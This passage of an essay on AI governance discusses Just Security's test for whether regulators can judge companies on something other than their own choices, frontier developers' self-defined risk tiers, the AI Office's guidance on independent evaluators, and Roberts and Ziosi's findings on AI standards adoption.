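Just Security's example of the harm is a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, which wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The agency had no published limit on errors that would have forced it to stop. The article attributes such gaps partly to a shortage of people who understand both law and engineering, and partly to companies' interest in keeping standards loose. It recommends that lawyers and engineers draft rules together instead of handing drafts back and forth.

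The argument applies less fully to frontier developers, because they have a published code written by independent experts. But Just Security proposes a useful test: whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. Parts of the code pass, since a regulator can check whether a company reported a serious breach within five days, and the company cannot drop hacking from its list of risks. The risk tiers mostly fail, because each company defines its own and then judges whether its model has reached them.

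The AI Office can reduce this weakness by comparing companies' tiers. If nine developers restrict a model once it can break into a defended network and a tenth does not, the tenth will have trouble justifying its tier. Comparison would not help if the whole industry chose lenient tiers, as it might under strong competition.

Schuett and colleagues would accept that companies' choices shape early practice, because they think developers are best placed to invent safety measures. The disagreement is over whether those choices will remain temporary. The AI Office has begun to add detail. It sent companies guidance on outside testing with its first requests and has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In the autumn of 2026 it was seeking experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations". If the guidance eventually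 requires evaluators who do not depend on the developer, the office will have a source of information that the company does not control.

International standards bodies are unlikely to supply the missing detail quickly. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in language models and found that few companies adopt such standards. Companies readily accept standards that make their products work together, because they all gain, but they usually need pressure from law, customers or public opinion to adopt standards that reduce harm to other people.

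Roberts and Ziosi recommend that established bodies handle well-understood problems and leave fast-moving technical questions to newer, more agile institutions. For frontier AI, that would leave much of the detailed work to organisations such as government AI institutes and industry consortia. The consortia have the same conflict of interest as their members, so a regulator would still need enough expertise to reject their advice.
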